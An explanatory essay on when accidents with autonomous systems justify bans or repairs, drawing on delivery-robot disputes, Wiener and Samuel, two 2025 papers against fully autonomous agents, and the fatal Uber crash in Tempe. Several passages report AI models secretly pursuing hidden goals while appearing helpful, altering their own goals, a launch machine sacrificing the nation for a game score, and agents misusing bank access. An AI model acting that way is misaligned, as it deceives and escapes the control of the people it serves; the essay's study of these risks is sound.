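# When an accident with autonomous technology justifies a ban and when it justifies a repair

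## Accidents, unintended consequences and the possible responses

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. When such a system accidentally harms someone, people tend to disagree about whether to stop the technology or repair it. Suppose a delivery robot on a city pavement swerves round a pushchair and knocks down a man of seventy, who breaks his hip. The company that owns it runs two hundred more like it and offers a software update within the week. A disability group wants robots permanently banned from pavements. The city council has to choose before it knows whether the fault lies in one robot's sensor or in the software that all the robots share. It may also be that nothing malfunctioned and that wheeled machines do not belong where people walk.

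### Autonomy, accidents and near misses

A system with some human supervision can still count as autonomous, but lawmakers may define the term more narrowly than everyday usage does. Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A delivery robot that picks its own path while an employee watches its cameras, ready to brake, is autonomous in the ordinary sense but would not meet the Act's definition. The difference matters after an injury because investigators can look for the cause in the employee's failure to brake as well as in the robot.

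An accident is a sudden unintended event that causes harm, and a near miss is one that could have caused harm but did not. In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for civil flying, counts an event as an accident if someone dies or is seriously injured, or if the aircraft suffers major damage, goes missing or cannot be reached. A "serious incident" is an event in which an accident nearly occurred. According to BAAI's *Important Definitions Taken from ICAO Annex 13*, a summary from Malta's air accident investigators, the difference between the two "lies only in the result". On the British government's page *Definition of aircraft accident and serious incident*, a serious injury includes any fracture except a simple one of the fingers, toes or nose. By that standard, the broken hip makes the robot's swerve an accident. If the man had been standing a foot to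 the left, the same swerve would have been a near miss, and an engineer could have learned as much from it because the cause would have been the same.

AI has no settled vocabulary for accidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on what an AI "incident" is as of July 2025, and its working definition covers both harmful events and near misses. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, separates them in *Name it to tame it*, where an AI incident involves actual harm and an AI hazard only potential harm. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are unavoidable in some complex and tightly coupled systems. According to the podcast Talking About Organizations, he counted an event as an accident only if it left the system itself unusable. Under that definition, a robot that broke a man's hip but kept moving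 undamaged would not have had an accident. Anyone comparing two counts of "accidents" or "incidents" therefore has to check what each count includes.

### Why actions have consequences that nobody expected

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the American sociologist Robert Merton gives five reasons why deliberate action so often has results that surprise the people who take it.

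Ignorance is the most obvious of Merton's sources of unintended consequences. People act before they know enough, often because they cannot wait. A company might, for example, put robots on the street before anyone has studied how guide dogs react to them. Error is a mistake in judging the situation or in carrying out the plan. Merton attributed much of it to habit, the assumption that what worked before will work again. Engineers make this mistake when they test a robot on wide suburban pavements and then send the same software downtown. Merton's third source, the "imperious immediacy of interest", is wanting one result so much that one does not consider the others. An example is a firm that raises its robots' speed to shorten delivery times without asking what a faster robot does to a person it hits.

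Basic values can have the same effect, because people who believe that an act is right in itself may not consider where it leads. Merton took his example from Max Weber's history of Protestantism, in which believers worked hard and spent little out of duty, grew rich, and found that their wealth made them less austere. The remaining source is a prediction that changes what it predicts. Marx forecast that workers would sink deeper into misery, and Merton suggested that this forecast helped spur them to organise, which slowed the decline.

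Error, impatience and ignorance call for different remedies. Better testing can catch an error, and a speed limit can restrain an impatient firm. Ignorance is harder for a council to address because nobody can write a test for a danger that no one has thought of.

Merton's word was "unanticipated", which differs from "unintended". An unintended consequence is an effect that the people behind an action or design did not aim for, whether or not they could have foreseen it. Later writers, and Merton himself, used the two words interchangeably, which hid a large class of effects that people foresee, do not want, and cause anyway. Global warming is one example, and the essay *Normal Accidents and Macro-Systems* compares it with the Chernobyl reactor disaster of 1986. Chernobyl was an accident, in which bad design and human error caused a meltdown that the designers and operators would have prevented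 if they had foreseen it. Warming was also unintended, but it is a harmful side effect of cars and power stations working as designed, not an accident. The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius predicted it in the 1890s.

Delivery robots have drawn complaints about both accidents and unintended consequences. MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'* reported in June 2026 that John Roberts, a Chicago resident, described collisions and injuries, including a person struck by a robot's safety flag. Roberts also complained that people frequently have to step into the street to let the robots pass. The collisions are accidents, and an engineer can look for their causes. A robot that takes up the width of a narrow pavement is not malfunctioning, and the likely remedies are fewer robots or wider streets. The OECD's definition of an AI incident covers both problems, since the harm may come from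 the "development, use or malfunction" of a system. A council that counted only malfunctions would miss the complaints about blocked pavements.

### From correction to prohibition

The council in the invented case has five kinds of response open to it, which run roughly from the mildest to the strictest.

| Response | Meaning | What the council might do |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Finding the cause of a failure and changing the system, its training or its operation so that the failure does not recur | Have the company repair the swerve and demonstrate the repair |
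| Restriction | A limit on where, when or how people may use a system, while other use goes on | Keep robots off narrow pavements, or hold them to walking pace |
| Suspension | A halt to a particular product or operator that ends on a stated condition | Take this company's robots off the streets until they pass a test |
| Moratorium | A temporary halt to a whole class of technology or research | Stop all companies' pavement robots for a year |
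| Prohibition | A halt with no built-in end, on a product, a use, a class of technology or its development | Outlaw pavement robots |

"Ban" is properly another word for prohibition, though newspapers and councils use it for almost any kind of halt.

Cities have restricted delivery robots to different degrees. San Francisco limits them to its less busy areas, according to MyJoyOnline, and Chicago has closed two small areas to them. Glendale, a city next to Los Angeles, considered a moratorium. Butcher's *Council Votes to Implement PDD Pilot Program* reports that the city council decided against an immediate one in July 2026, after hearing from one operator that its robots had made 20,000 deliveries there since January 2025 and saved as many car trips. In September, the council instead adopted a one-year trial with two operators and at most 30 robots each, according to Butcher's *Privacy Issues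 and Flock Cameras*. The mayor, who had first raised the matter, voted against the trial.

Lawmakers have written similar scales into statute. Under *Article 93* of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a company providing a general-purpose AI model to comply with its existing duties, to reduce a risk where an evaluation has raised serious concern about harm across the Union, or to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* allows the Secretary of State to vary, suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation, although these powers take effect only when ministers separately bring them into force.

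The order of strictness is only rough, because a measure's severity depends on how much it stops and for how long. A company might prefer a week's suspension to a permanent restriction to three streets. A council has to decide both the scope and the duration, whatever it calls the measure.

### What stops, and until when

A halt can apply to one robot, to every robot running a given version of the software, to a use such as delivery on pavements, to all delivery robots, or to research on them. Under the British Act, an authorisation may cover individual vehicles or a whole type, and the Secretary of State must describe a type so that the safety assessment holds equally for every vehicle in it. The same reasoning can help set the scope of a halt. A loose sensor is a reason to pull in one robot for repair, and a bug in the steering software is a reason to pull in all two hundred. To justify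 stopping rival companies' robots as well, the council would need evidence of a class-wide fault, one that comes from what all systems of the kind share.

Stopping research goes further, because it keeps the product from existing. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas distinguishes delaying a technology from "restraint", which means holding off indefinitely on developing it, or at least on deploying it. Maas collected dozens of historical cases. For example, worries about risk and cost ended work on nuclear-powered aircraft, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons. Motives were often mixed, and Maas cautions that the record offers no reliable recipe for AI.

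Even a broad halt usually has exceptions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) discusses a worldwide halt to advanced AI development that would let people keep using narrow AI systems in biology and medicine. The list of permitted activities would grow as understanding of AI improved. Governments could lift the halt once there was "justified confidence" that further development would not end in catastrophe.

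"Justified confidence" is an end condition, and end conditions are difficult to write. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines them for a treaty that would cap the computing power used to train any one AI system. It separates relaxation conditions, which raise the cap, from termination conditions, which end the agreement. Possible conditions include a fixed time limit, a right of each state to withdraw, and a finding by a council of experts that the risk has fallen far enough. A treaty could also have no end condition, which would make it a prohibition.

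The main difficulty is that a condition for ending a ban is seldom both easy to check and close to what matters. A six-month limit is easy to check, but the robots may be no safer when it ends, and the company may have spent the time building more of them. A ban that lasts "until the robots are safe" addresses safety directly, but the council and the company could argue for years about whether the robots are safe. Finke found that existing arms-control and environmental treaties largely avoid the problem. They have rules for a state that wants to leave early, but none sets criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. As a compromise, Finke suggests a fixed period during which a new organisation works out what would have to be true for development to resume safely.

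What happens if nobody acts also matters. Chicago's trial of delivery robots will not continue past May 2027 unless the city council acts, according to the CBS News article *Chicago Ald. Daniel La Spata seeks feedback about rolling delivery robots*, so the robots will leave the streets by default. A six-month suspension with no review would instead let them return automatically.

### Stopping in order to repair

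A suspension combines a ban with a repair, since it stops the system so that someone can fix it without further injuries. Aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes and let it fly again once Boeing had changed it. Under the British Act, the Secretary of State may suspend a vehicle's authorisation on mere suspicion that it no longer meets its requirements, while investigating whether it does. The suspension may last only as long as it takes to investigate and act on the findings.

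Some of the opposing sides disagree less than they seem to. Roberts's petition in Chicago, with about 4,400 signatures, asks the city to suspend the robots until it has carried out safety tests and set clear rules. A company confident in its repairs could accept most of that and argue only about how long the suspension should last. The disability group in the invented case could not make a similar compromise if its members object to sharing the pavement with machines at all, because even a robot that never hit anyone would be in their way.

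The wording of a suspension's end condition determines how much room it leaves for repair. A company has a reason to find the fault if the condition is a test it can pass. But no company can prove that its robots will never injure anyone, so a suspension that requires such proof is in effect a ban. *Toronto city council votes to ban pavement robots* (Carey, 2021) reports that in December 2021 the council voted to keep delivery robots off pavements and cycle lanes until a provincial pilot scheme was in place. This was widely called a ban, but the end condition made it a moratorium. Because that condition depended on the province, Tiny Mile, whose robots had been carrying restaurant orders in the city, could not have ended the moratorium by improving them. Toronto's pavements were still closed to delivery robots in June 2026.

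## The case for stopping and the case for repairing, stated as arguments

The disability group and the robot company in the invented case could agree on every fact about the broken hip and still draw opposite conclusions. Each side relies on claims about robots, repairs and alternatives that it seldom states. Writing these claims out as premises lets readers check them one at a time.

### The argument for stopping

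1. The system caused harm that nobody intended.
2. The cause lies in the system's autonomy, and not in one build, part or operator.
3. Harm of the same kind will recur despite repairs.
4. The expected harm outweighs the benefit.
5. No narrower measure would be enough.
6. Therefore, people should stop developing such systems.

The accident establishes only the first premise, which is also true of ladders and ovens. The premise about autonomy would be true if the robot swerved because no machine can predict how people on a pavement will move, but false if it swerved because of a loose sensor. Whether the harm will recur is a separate question, because a fault can affect every robot of a kind and still be easy to remove. If all the manufacturers had bought the same defective sensor, for example, replacing it would fix all their robots.

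Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. A fleet with a one-in-ten chance of breaking one hip each month has an expected harm of 1.2 broken hips a year. The council would then have to decide how many delivered dinners are worth a broken hip, and it can't find that number in any accident report.

The conclusion also goes further than the premises, which concern the use of robots. A council could accept all five premises and ban robots from pavements, but still let engineers keep building them in a warehouse. The case for stopping development needs another premise, either that whatever engineers build will end up in use or that building it is dangerous in itself. Neither is very plausible for delivery robots. Building could be dangerous, though, for a program that can reach the internet while its makers are still testing it.

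Someone with an objection of principle, which would still hold if robots never hurt anyone, needs none of these premises.

### The argument for repairing

1. Failures reveal their causes.
2. Engineers can remove those causes.
3. The repairs do not create worse faults.
4. The harm that happens in the meantime is tolerable.
5. Someone will make the owner carry out the repairs.
6. Therefore, people should repair such systems and go on developing them.

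A robot's records may show that it swerved but not why, especially if it learned to steer from examples and has no single line of code to correct. A repair can also create a new danger. A robot modified to brake instead of swerving might stop suddenly in front of a wheelchair user. Perrow's view that some accidents are unavoidable implies that engineers cannot remove the causes in the systems he had in mind.

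The premise about tolerable harm doesn't specify who has to tolerate it, and the man with the broken hip may never have ordered a delivery. Some critics of advanced AI argue that there may be only one try, in which case nobody would be left to learn from the failure. The last premise depends more on the company's incentives than on engineering. If compensation costs less than a redesign, the company has no financial reason to repair anything until a court, an insurer or the council creates one.

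Each argument depends on all its premises, which makes both weaker than they sound. Suppose a council member thinks each of the four disputed premises for stopping is 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it. The chance that all four are true is 41 per cent (0.8 multiplied by itself four times). A colleague with equal confidence in each of the five premises for repairing arrives at 33 per cent. These figures don't settle how either should vote, since a 41 per cent chance may be enough to justify stopping if the harm would be grave. But refuting one argument does not prove the other, and if both fail, the council can still choose restrictions or a suspension.

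### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel argued over some of these premises in 1960. Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines can exceed some of their designers' limitations, and that this may make them both effective and dangerous.

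His main example was an IBM program that played checkers. It went back over past games and changed the weight it gave to factors its programmer had supplied, such as the number and mobility of the pieces. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the programmer.

Wiener allowed that people may eventually be able to understand anything a machine does, but he worried that they would understand it too late. An off switch is of little use to an operator who does not know when to press it. Wiener compared such an operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he does not know the position of his body. The danger can exist even when events unfold slowly. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory set to maximise production, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped.

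Wiener also argued that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they should be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. He applied this to a machine that would decide when to launch nuclear weapons. It would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the scoring in those games did not match what the country actually wanted, the machine might sacrifice the nation to get a winning score. This is an argument against relying on repair, because the failure that would reveal the fault could itself destroy the nation.

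Wiener asked scientists to use their full imagination to work out where new powers might lead, and he rejected the assumption that faster adoption is always better, but he did not call for a ban.

Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. According to extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine has no will and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", except when it occasionally malfunctions. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* includes the words "Wiener to the contrary" in its version of the "nothing comes out" sentence.

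The two claims are compatible. Samuel was explaining where a machine's behaviour comes from, and Wiener doubted that anyone could foresee it in time. The programmer lost to a program whose weights followed from rules he had written. Samuel's view supports the argument for repairing, because if everything a machine does comes from what people put in, they can in principle find the cause of a failure and remove it. But they may not find it before someone is hurt. Samuel also made an exception for malfunctions, which is a large one in a dispute about accidents.

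In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) wrote that artificial intelligence is "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments on Wiener's work sent to the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and complained that people who shared them were blaming the computer for human failings. He pointed out that Wiener had once thought much the same. In 1952 Wiener had written that the dangers of the machine were merely those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Two decades without a disaster are some evidence for Samuel's view of the computers of that time, but much weaker evidence about more capable machines. Samuel himself expected that the latest advances in chips would have made Wiener more worried.

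### Five levels of AI agent

Later writers opposed a narrower range of systems. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, describe five levels of agent according to how much of a program's behaviour the AI model controls. They oppose only the fully autonomous level and accept the other four. The office assistant in the table is an invented example.

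| Level | What the model controls | An office assistant at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Summarises an email and displays the summary |
| Router | Which of several ready-made paths the program follows | Sends complaints to one folder and orders to another |
| Tool call | Which tool the program uses, and with what inputs | Looks up a customer's order |
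| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop | Checks the stock, issues a refund and writes to the customer |
| Fully autonomous agent | The code itself, which the model writes and runs | Writes a new refund program and puts it to work |

Mitchell and colleagues compared the levels using statements about agents from industry surveys, case studies and news articles. They sorted the benefits and risks under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and fairness, and concluded that the risks to people increase as a user gives up more control. Steps that look safe one at a time can combine to do harm. An agent given access to a bank account to shop for its owner could also empty the account. At the first four levels, developers control which code the agent can use and can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can open a security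 hole that no developer foresaw.

Some benefits also grow with autonomy, including how much help an agent can give and sometimes how efficiently it works. Mitchell and colleagues nevertheless find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, but many foreseeable harms. They recommend semi-autonomous systems that people can reliably override. Supporters of full autonomy have argued that it could help explain human intelligence or offset human error. Mitchell and colleagues reply that even an artificial general intelligence, if anyone builds one, should remain under some human control.

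The paper analyzes what might go wrong, based largely on product descriptions, and gives no accident rates for the five levels. The rise in risk with autonomy is therefore a reasoned expectation, though a plausible one, because a program with more options has more ways to fail. The finding that the top level has no clear benefit is harder to accept, because the paper lists benefits that increase with autonomy and does not show that they stop increasing before that level.

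It is also unclear what a ban would cover, because the paper defines full autonomy in two ways. Its table of levels counts any model that creates and runs new code as fully autonomous, which would include a coding assistant that writes a ten-line script and tries it out. Elsewhere the paper defines full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude the same assistant if it worked inside a sealed test environment. A legislator would have to choose between the definitions, and the first would prohibit far more.

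### The false missile alarm of 1980

Mitchell and colleagues support their conclusion with a near miss. In 1980, by their account, American computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way to North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations and command posts prepared for war. People then compared different warning systems and found that the alarm was false. (The news article they cite has a headline about another false alarm, in 1979.)

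The computers in this story issued a warning, and people decided what to do about it. This makes it a good example of why human control is worth keeping, as the paper recommends. It is weaker evidence about fully autonomous systems, because none was involved. A machine with authority to launch missiles might have started a war on the same data, or its designers might have programmed it to compare several warning systems before acting. The check worked partly because people made it and partly because they had independent sources to compare, and we can't tell from this example which mattered more.

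The alarm is also hard to assess using the five levels, because a system's autonomy is only part of the risk, and what the system can affect may matter more. Nothing in the account suggests that the warning computers wrote their own code, so they would have ranked well below the top of the scale. Yet a simple program connected directly to the missiles would be far more dangerous than a code-writing agent on a computer connected to nothing.

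Human checking also takes time. In *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, Hong (2004) describes how the move from bombers to missiles shortened this time. A president who sent bombers had two or three hours to recall them before they reached the point of no return. With missiles, he had a few minutes to decide, and nobody could recall them after launch. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, listed five ways a nuclear war could start and considered an accident, such as a false alarm or a mechanical failure, the most likely. A person who must approve a launch within minutes may have no time to compare anything, which was Wiener's point about off switches.

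Relying on close calls is also a problem because, if people had failed to catch a false alarm of this kind, there might have been few survivors to write about it. Nearly all the known cases are therefore ones in which human checking worked, however reliable it really is.

### Machines that set their own goals

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025), a second paper against full autonomy, defines it differently, using a scale with three levels. A system at the lowest level pursues objectives that people have set. At the middle level it can also adapt to changes in its surroundings, and at the highest it can develop objectives of its own. The paper calls a system fully autonomous if it is at the highest level and lacks "responsible human oversight".

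The two definitions cover different machines. An agent that writes and runs its own code to complete a task for its user is at the top of the five-level scale, but it has not set its own objectives. A system that chose its own goals and pursued them with a fixed set of tools would be at the top of the Swedish scale only. A law based on either definition would miss some of what the other is meant to prevent.

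Adewumi and colleagues offer 12 arguments, beginning with the threat to human survival. An AI system might replace its given goal with one that harms humanity, and they cite research in which advanced models altered their goals. They add that autonomous weapons at the middle level, without human oversight, would be enough to pose such a threat. This concession raises the same difficulty as the missile alarm, because it places one of the gravest dangers below the level they want to rule out.

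Their next argument is that AI systems which learn from examples pick up human faults such as prejudice and deception. They point to an experiment in which models appeared helpful while secretly pursuing other goals, and they warn that people might discover such behaviour only after a system is in use. If so, nobody would learn the cause of a failure in time to repair it. Samuel could reply, correctly, that the machine learned deception from human examples in its training data, but nobody meant to teach it that.

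Adewumi and colleagues want human oversight partly because bias and deception have persisted in people for generations, but the overseers will also be people, prone to the same faults. A human supervisor may still catch errors that a machine misses, as long as the two do not make the same mistakes.

They also reject any time limit on their position because they think some of their arguments will never expire. In the council's terms, this makes their position a prohibition, not a moratorium. The reasoning is too quick, because a permanent danger can still shrink. If someone invented a reliable test for hidden goals, it would remove much of the reason for the prohibition.

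Neither paper accepts the whole argument for stopping. Both argue that a narrower measure, requiring human control, is enough for most autonomous systems, and both support banning only the systems that lack such control.

### Learning from accidents

The fullest defence of continuing to use the technology starts from the claim that engineers can learn some things only from use. Laboratory tests cover the dangers that somebody has thought of, while an accident gives engineers a real failure to study in detail. If they can reproduce it under controlled conditions, they can find out what triggered it, test remedies and look for the same fault elsewhere. Air accident investigators work this way, even though everyone already agrees that aircraft should be safe. On this view, an accident is valuable mainly because engineers can study it, and only secondarily because it can alarm politicians.

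The same reasoning supports an objection to moratoriums. A halt that lasts until a technology is safe would prevent people from gaining the experience that could make it safe, so it would either never end or end with people knowing little more than before. A permanent halt might require a government with so much power over computing that the government itself became a danger. On this argument, the remaining option is to find problems while they are small and fix them as they arise.

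This argument is persuasive for delivery robots, whose failures are mostly small and visible, but less so as an objection to every halt. If the council suspends one company's robots, engineers can still test them in a closed yard and learn from robots in other cities. The argument also depends on small failures coming before large ones and resembling them. Relying on that could be fatal with Wiener's nuclear launch machine.

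SE Gyges, in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on accidents. Gyges regards AI as a roughly normal science, dangerous in the way that physics and biology are, though perhaps more so. Gyges therefore favors reducing its risks with measures such as safety evaluations, criteria for releasing models, and interpretability research, which studies how a model arrives at its output. The essay argues against the claim that sufficiently advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone and that a complete and lasting ban is therefore the only rational response.

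The essay supports the argument for repairing less than it first appears to. Gyges doubts that society can make good collective decisions about AI and treats this as a human problem, not a fault in the technology. But repair depends on human institutions too, because someone has to make the owner do it. The essay also gives some support to the case for stopping, since it says advanced AI needs so much electricity and computing power that perhaps five companies do all the leading research. If that is right, a government could enforce a halt by watching a few large companies rather than everyone.

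### The injuries that nobody sees

Both arguments depend on comparing harms, and accidents distort the comparison. The man with the broken hip can be identified and may have a lawyer, while a woman whom a delivery moped would have hit if a robot had not replaced it does not know that she escaped. This makes a technology already in use look worse than it is. In a city that has never allowed robots, they look better than they are, because nobody can identify the people whom the ban has spared.

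The alternative has accidents of its own, and a small calculation shows how they affect the case for a ban. Suppose that robots injure 3 people in every 100,000 deliveries, and that cars and mopeds injure 5. Let *s* be the share of robot deliveries that would go by car or moped after a ban. For every 100,000 robot deliveries that it stops, the ban then prevents this many injuries:

3 − 5*s*

If every delivery moved to cars and mopeds, *s* would be 1 and the ban would cause two extra injuries. If only half moved, because the other customers walked to the shop or cooked at home, the ban would prevent half an injury, even though robots are safer than cars and mopeds. The break-even point is 0.6. The operator in Glendale who counted every robot delivery as a car trip saved in effect assumed that *s* is 1.

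The council would still have to count the deliveries that nobody made, which may matter a great deal to customers who cannot easily leave home. The calculation also treats all injuries as equal and adds them up across the whole city, so it doesn't show that a ban might move injuries from pedestrians to moped riders.

### Bans and repairs that backfire

A ban is a deliberate action, so Merton's five reasons for unexpected results apply to it too. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman used the name "perversity" for the argument that trying to improve something will make it worse. He traced the argument through two centuries of opposition to the French Revolution, wider voting rights and the welfare state. Hirschman accepted that perverse effects occur, but he thought people claimed them far more often than they happened.

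A ban on delivery robots would be perverse in his sense if *s* were above 0.6, because it would increase injuries. If *s* were 0.4, new moped accidents would cancel two thirds of the benefit, but the ban would still make people safer. Opponents of a ban often show that it would have a bad side effect and then speak as if they had shown that it would backfire. SE Gyges claims more cautiously that campaigning for a complete ban on AI is likely to be counterproductive because it makes better measures harder to introduce. This could well happen, but the campaign would be perverse only if the lost measures would have prevented more harm than it does.

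Repairs can also lead to more injuries. Mitchell and colleagues observe that people are more likely to trust a system wrongly if it is right most of the time. After a good repair, pedestrians might stop watching out for the robots, and the company might dismiss the employee who watches the cameras. The repair might also reassure the council enough to allow more robots. If injuries per robot fall by half but the number of robots triples, total injuries rise by half.

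Anyone who makes a perversity argument needs to explain how the remedy would cause harm and estimate how much. Supporters of a ban or a repair should give the council the same kind of estimate for their own proposals.

### Five questions that decide between them

The two arguments part on five questions.

1. *What does the accident show?* The case for stopping needs evidence that the cause lies in autonomy itself. The case for repairing needs a failure that investigators can explain. A single swerve may provide neither, and the same swerve in robots from three unrelated manufacturers would be much better evidence of a class-wide fault.

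2. *Can anyone remove the fault?* A repair has to work outside the test that engineers designed for it, and it must not introduce something worse. Samuel's principle gives a reason to look for the cause. It does not guarantee that the company will find it.

3. *Can people survive further failures?* The answer affects how much proof to demand about the others. A city can afford to be wrong once about a robot's brakes, and it will then know more. With a machine that launches missiles, even a small chance that the repair has failed may be too much.

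4. *What would stopping cost?* The cost includes the benefits that people lose and the accidents of whatever they use instead. It also depends on the length of the halt and on whether research can continue.

5. *Would a narrower measure do?* Human control is the answer in both of the 2025 papers, but it works only if the person has enough time and information to intervene. Other measures depend on enforcement. If the council has nobody to check how fast the robots travel, a speed limit will prevent few injuries, and the council is back to choosing between a ban and the company's word.

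## What an accident shows about a technology

The council cannot learn much from one broken hip until it knows how many deliveries the robots had made. An accident rate is the number of accidents divided by the exposure, the amount of activity in which one could have happened, such as miles driven, hours flown or deliveries made. One broken hip would be alarming in a thousand deliveries but probably not in ten million.

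Data on exposure, such as miles driven, are often harder to find than data on accidents. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes its mileage. According to IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, other operators of highly automated vehicles publish little or none, and no national rule requires them to. Newspapers still report the crashes, so readers often learn the number of crashes without the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

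### Updating an estimate

Even when both the number of accidents and the amount of use are known, dividing one by the other gives unreliable results if accidents are rare. A company whose robot injures someone on its first day has an extremely high accident rate, and a company that has had no accidents has a rate of zero. Neither rate is a credible estimate of the risk. Bayesian updating avoids both problems by starting with an earlier estimate of the risk, called the prior, and adjusting it based on the accident record.

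The usual model assumes that accidents happen independently of one another, at a constant average rate λ. The probability of exactly *k* accidents in an exposure *t* then follows the Poisson distribution, where exp(x) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x:

(λt)ᵏ × exp(−λt) / k!

For the prior, statisticians often choose a gamma distribution, a curve over the possible values of λ that is proportional to λᵃ⁻¹ × exp(−bλ). Its mean is *a*/*b*. Multiplying the prior by the Poisson probability gives another gamma curve, with *a* + *k* in place of *a* and *b* + *t* in place of *b*. The estimated rate therefore moves from *a*/*b* to

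(a + k) / (b + t)

The prior works as if the council had already seen *a* accidents in an exposure of *b*. Suppose that its knowledge of robots elsewhere is equivalent to a record of 3 injuries in 100,000 deliveries. If the local fleet injures one person in its first 1,000 deliveries, the raw rate is 100 per 100,000, but the updated estimate is 4 in 101,000, or about 4 per 100,000. If the fleet instead injures one person in 100,000 deliveries, the estimate falls to 2 per 100,000. The council should then consider the robots safer than it did before, even though a man broke his hip, because it expected three injuries in that many deliveries and saw one.

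### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's self-driving division had fitted with its own sensors and software. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before impact from the car's records.

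| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The system reclassified her as an unknown object and predicted that she would stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The system classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that it would travel along the next lane |
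| 1.5 | The system classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | The system recognised that a collision was imminent and began a one-second delay before any emergency braking |
| 0.2 | The delay ended, and an alarm sounded as the system planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator took the steering wheel |

The sensors had detected Herzberg in time, but the software discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. They had added a one-second delay before hard braking or swerving because they worried that false alarms would trigger these maneuvers. If full braking within the system's limits could no longer prevent a collision, the software did not brake hard even to reduce the impact.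 Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during self-driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere.

All this left the operator as the main safeguard, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It gave her distraction as the probable cause and listed other contributing factors: Uber's poor assessment of risks, its weak supervision of operators, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

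Uber stopped all testing on public roads the next day. On 26 March, Arizona's governor ordered the state's transport department to suspend Uber's permission to test there. In May, the company closed its Arizona programme and dismissed 300 test drivers (Pullen, 2018, *Uber’s Autonomous Driving Program to Shut Down in Arizona Following Fatal Crash*). Prosecutors later charged the operator, but Uber was not held liable, according to Green's *Death By Uber 1*.

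Uber resumed testing that December, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles an hour. Each car again had two people in it, and a camera monitored the driver's attention. Uber had removed the braking delay, turned the Volvo's emergency braking back on and changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision.

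### How much one death proves

Uber's self-driving cars had covered about 3 million miles by the time of the crash. NVIDIA (2018), which supplied their processors, reported more than 2 million autonomous miles on 7 January. Claims Journal's *Uber Nearing Self-Driving Cars Without Human Backup Driver* (2018) reported that month that the fleet was covering 80,000 miles a week, which would add 800,000 miles in the ten weeks before the crash. Streetsblog USA's *Car Companies Failed at Regulating Themselves* (2018) also put the total at about 3 million, and compared it with one death per 86 million miles for human drivers in the United States, or just under 1.2 per 100 million.

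At the human drivers' rate, the expected number of deaths in 3 million miles is 0.036. Uber's cars had one death in 3 million miles, a rate 28 times as high, but one death is far too little evidence to establish that ratio. It is more useful to compare how likely exactly one death would have been under different assumptions. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, the Poisson formula gives a probability of 3.5 per cent. If they were ten times worse, the expected number of deaths would be 0.36 and the probability of exactly one would be 25 per cent. The death therefore favours the second assumption over the first by about 7 to 1.

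An error in the mileage would hardly matter. If the true figure were 2 million, the ratio would be 8 to 1. Counting the wrong cars' miles matters much more. In *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, posted to a safety engineers' mailing list four days after the crash, Smith (2018) imagined that the death had happened in California, where driverless cars had covered only about 485,000 miles in 2017. He got a rate about 200 times the human one, but doubted it because a single death is too small a number to be reliable.

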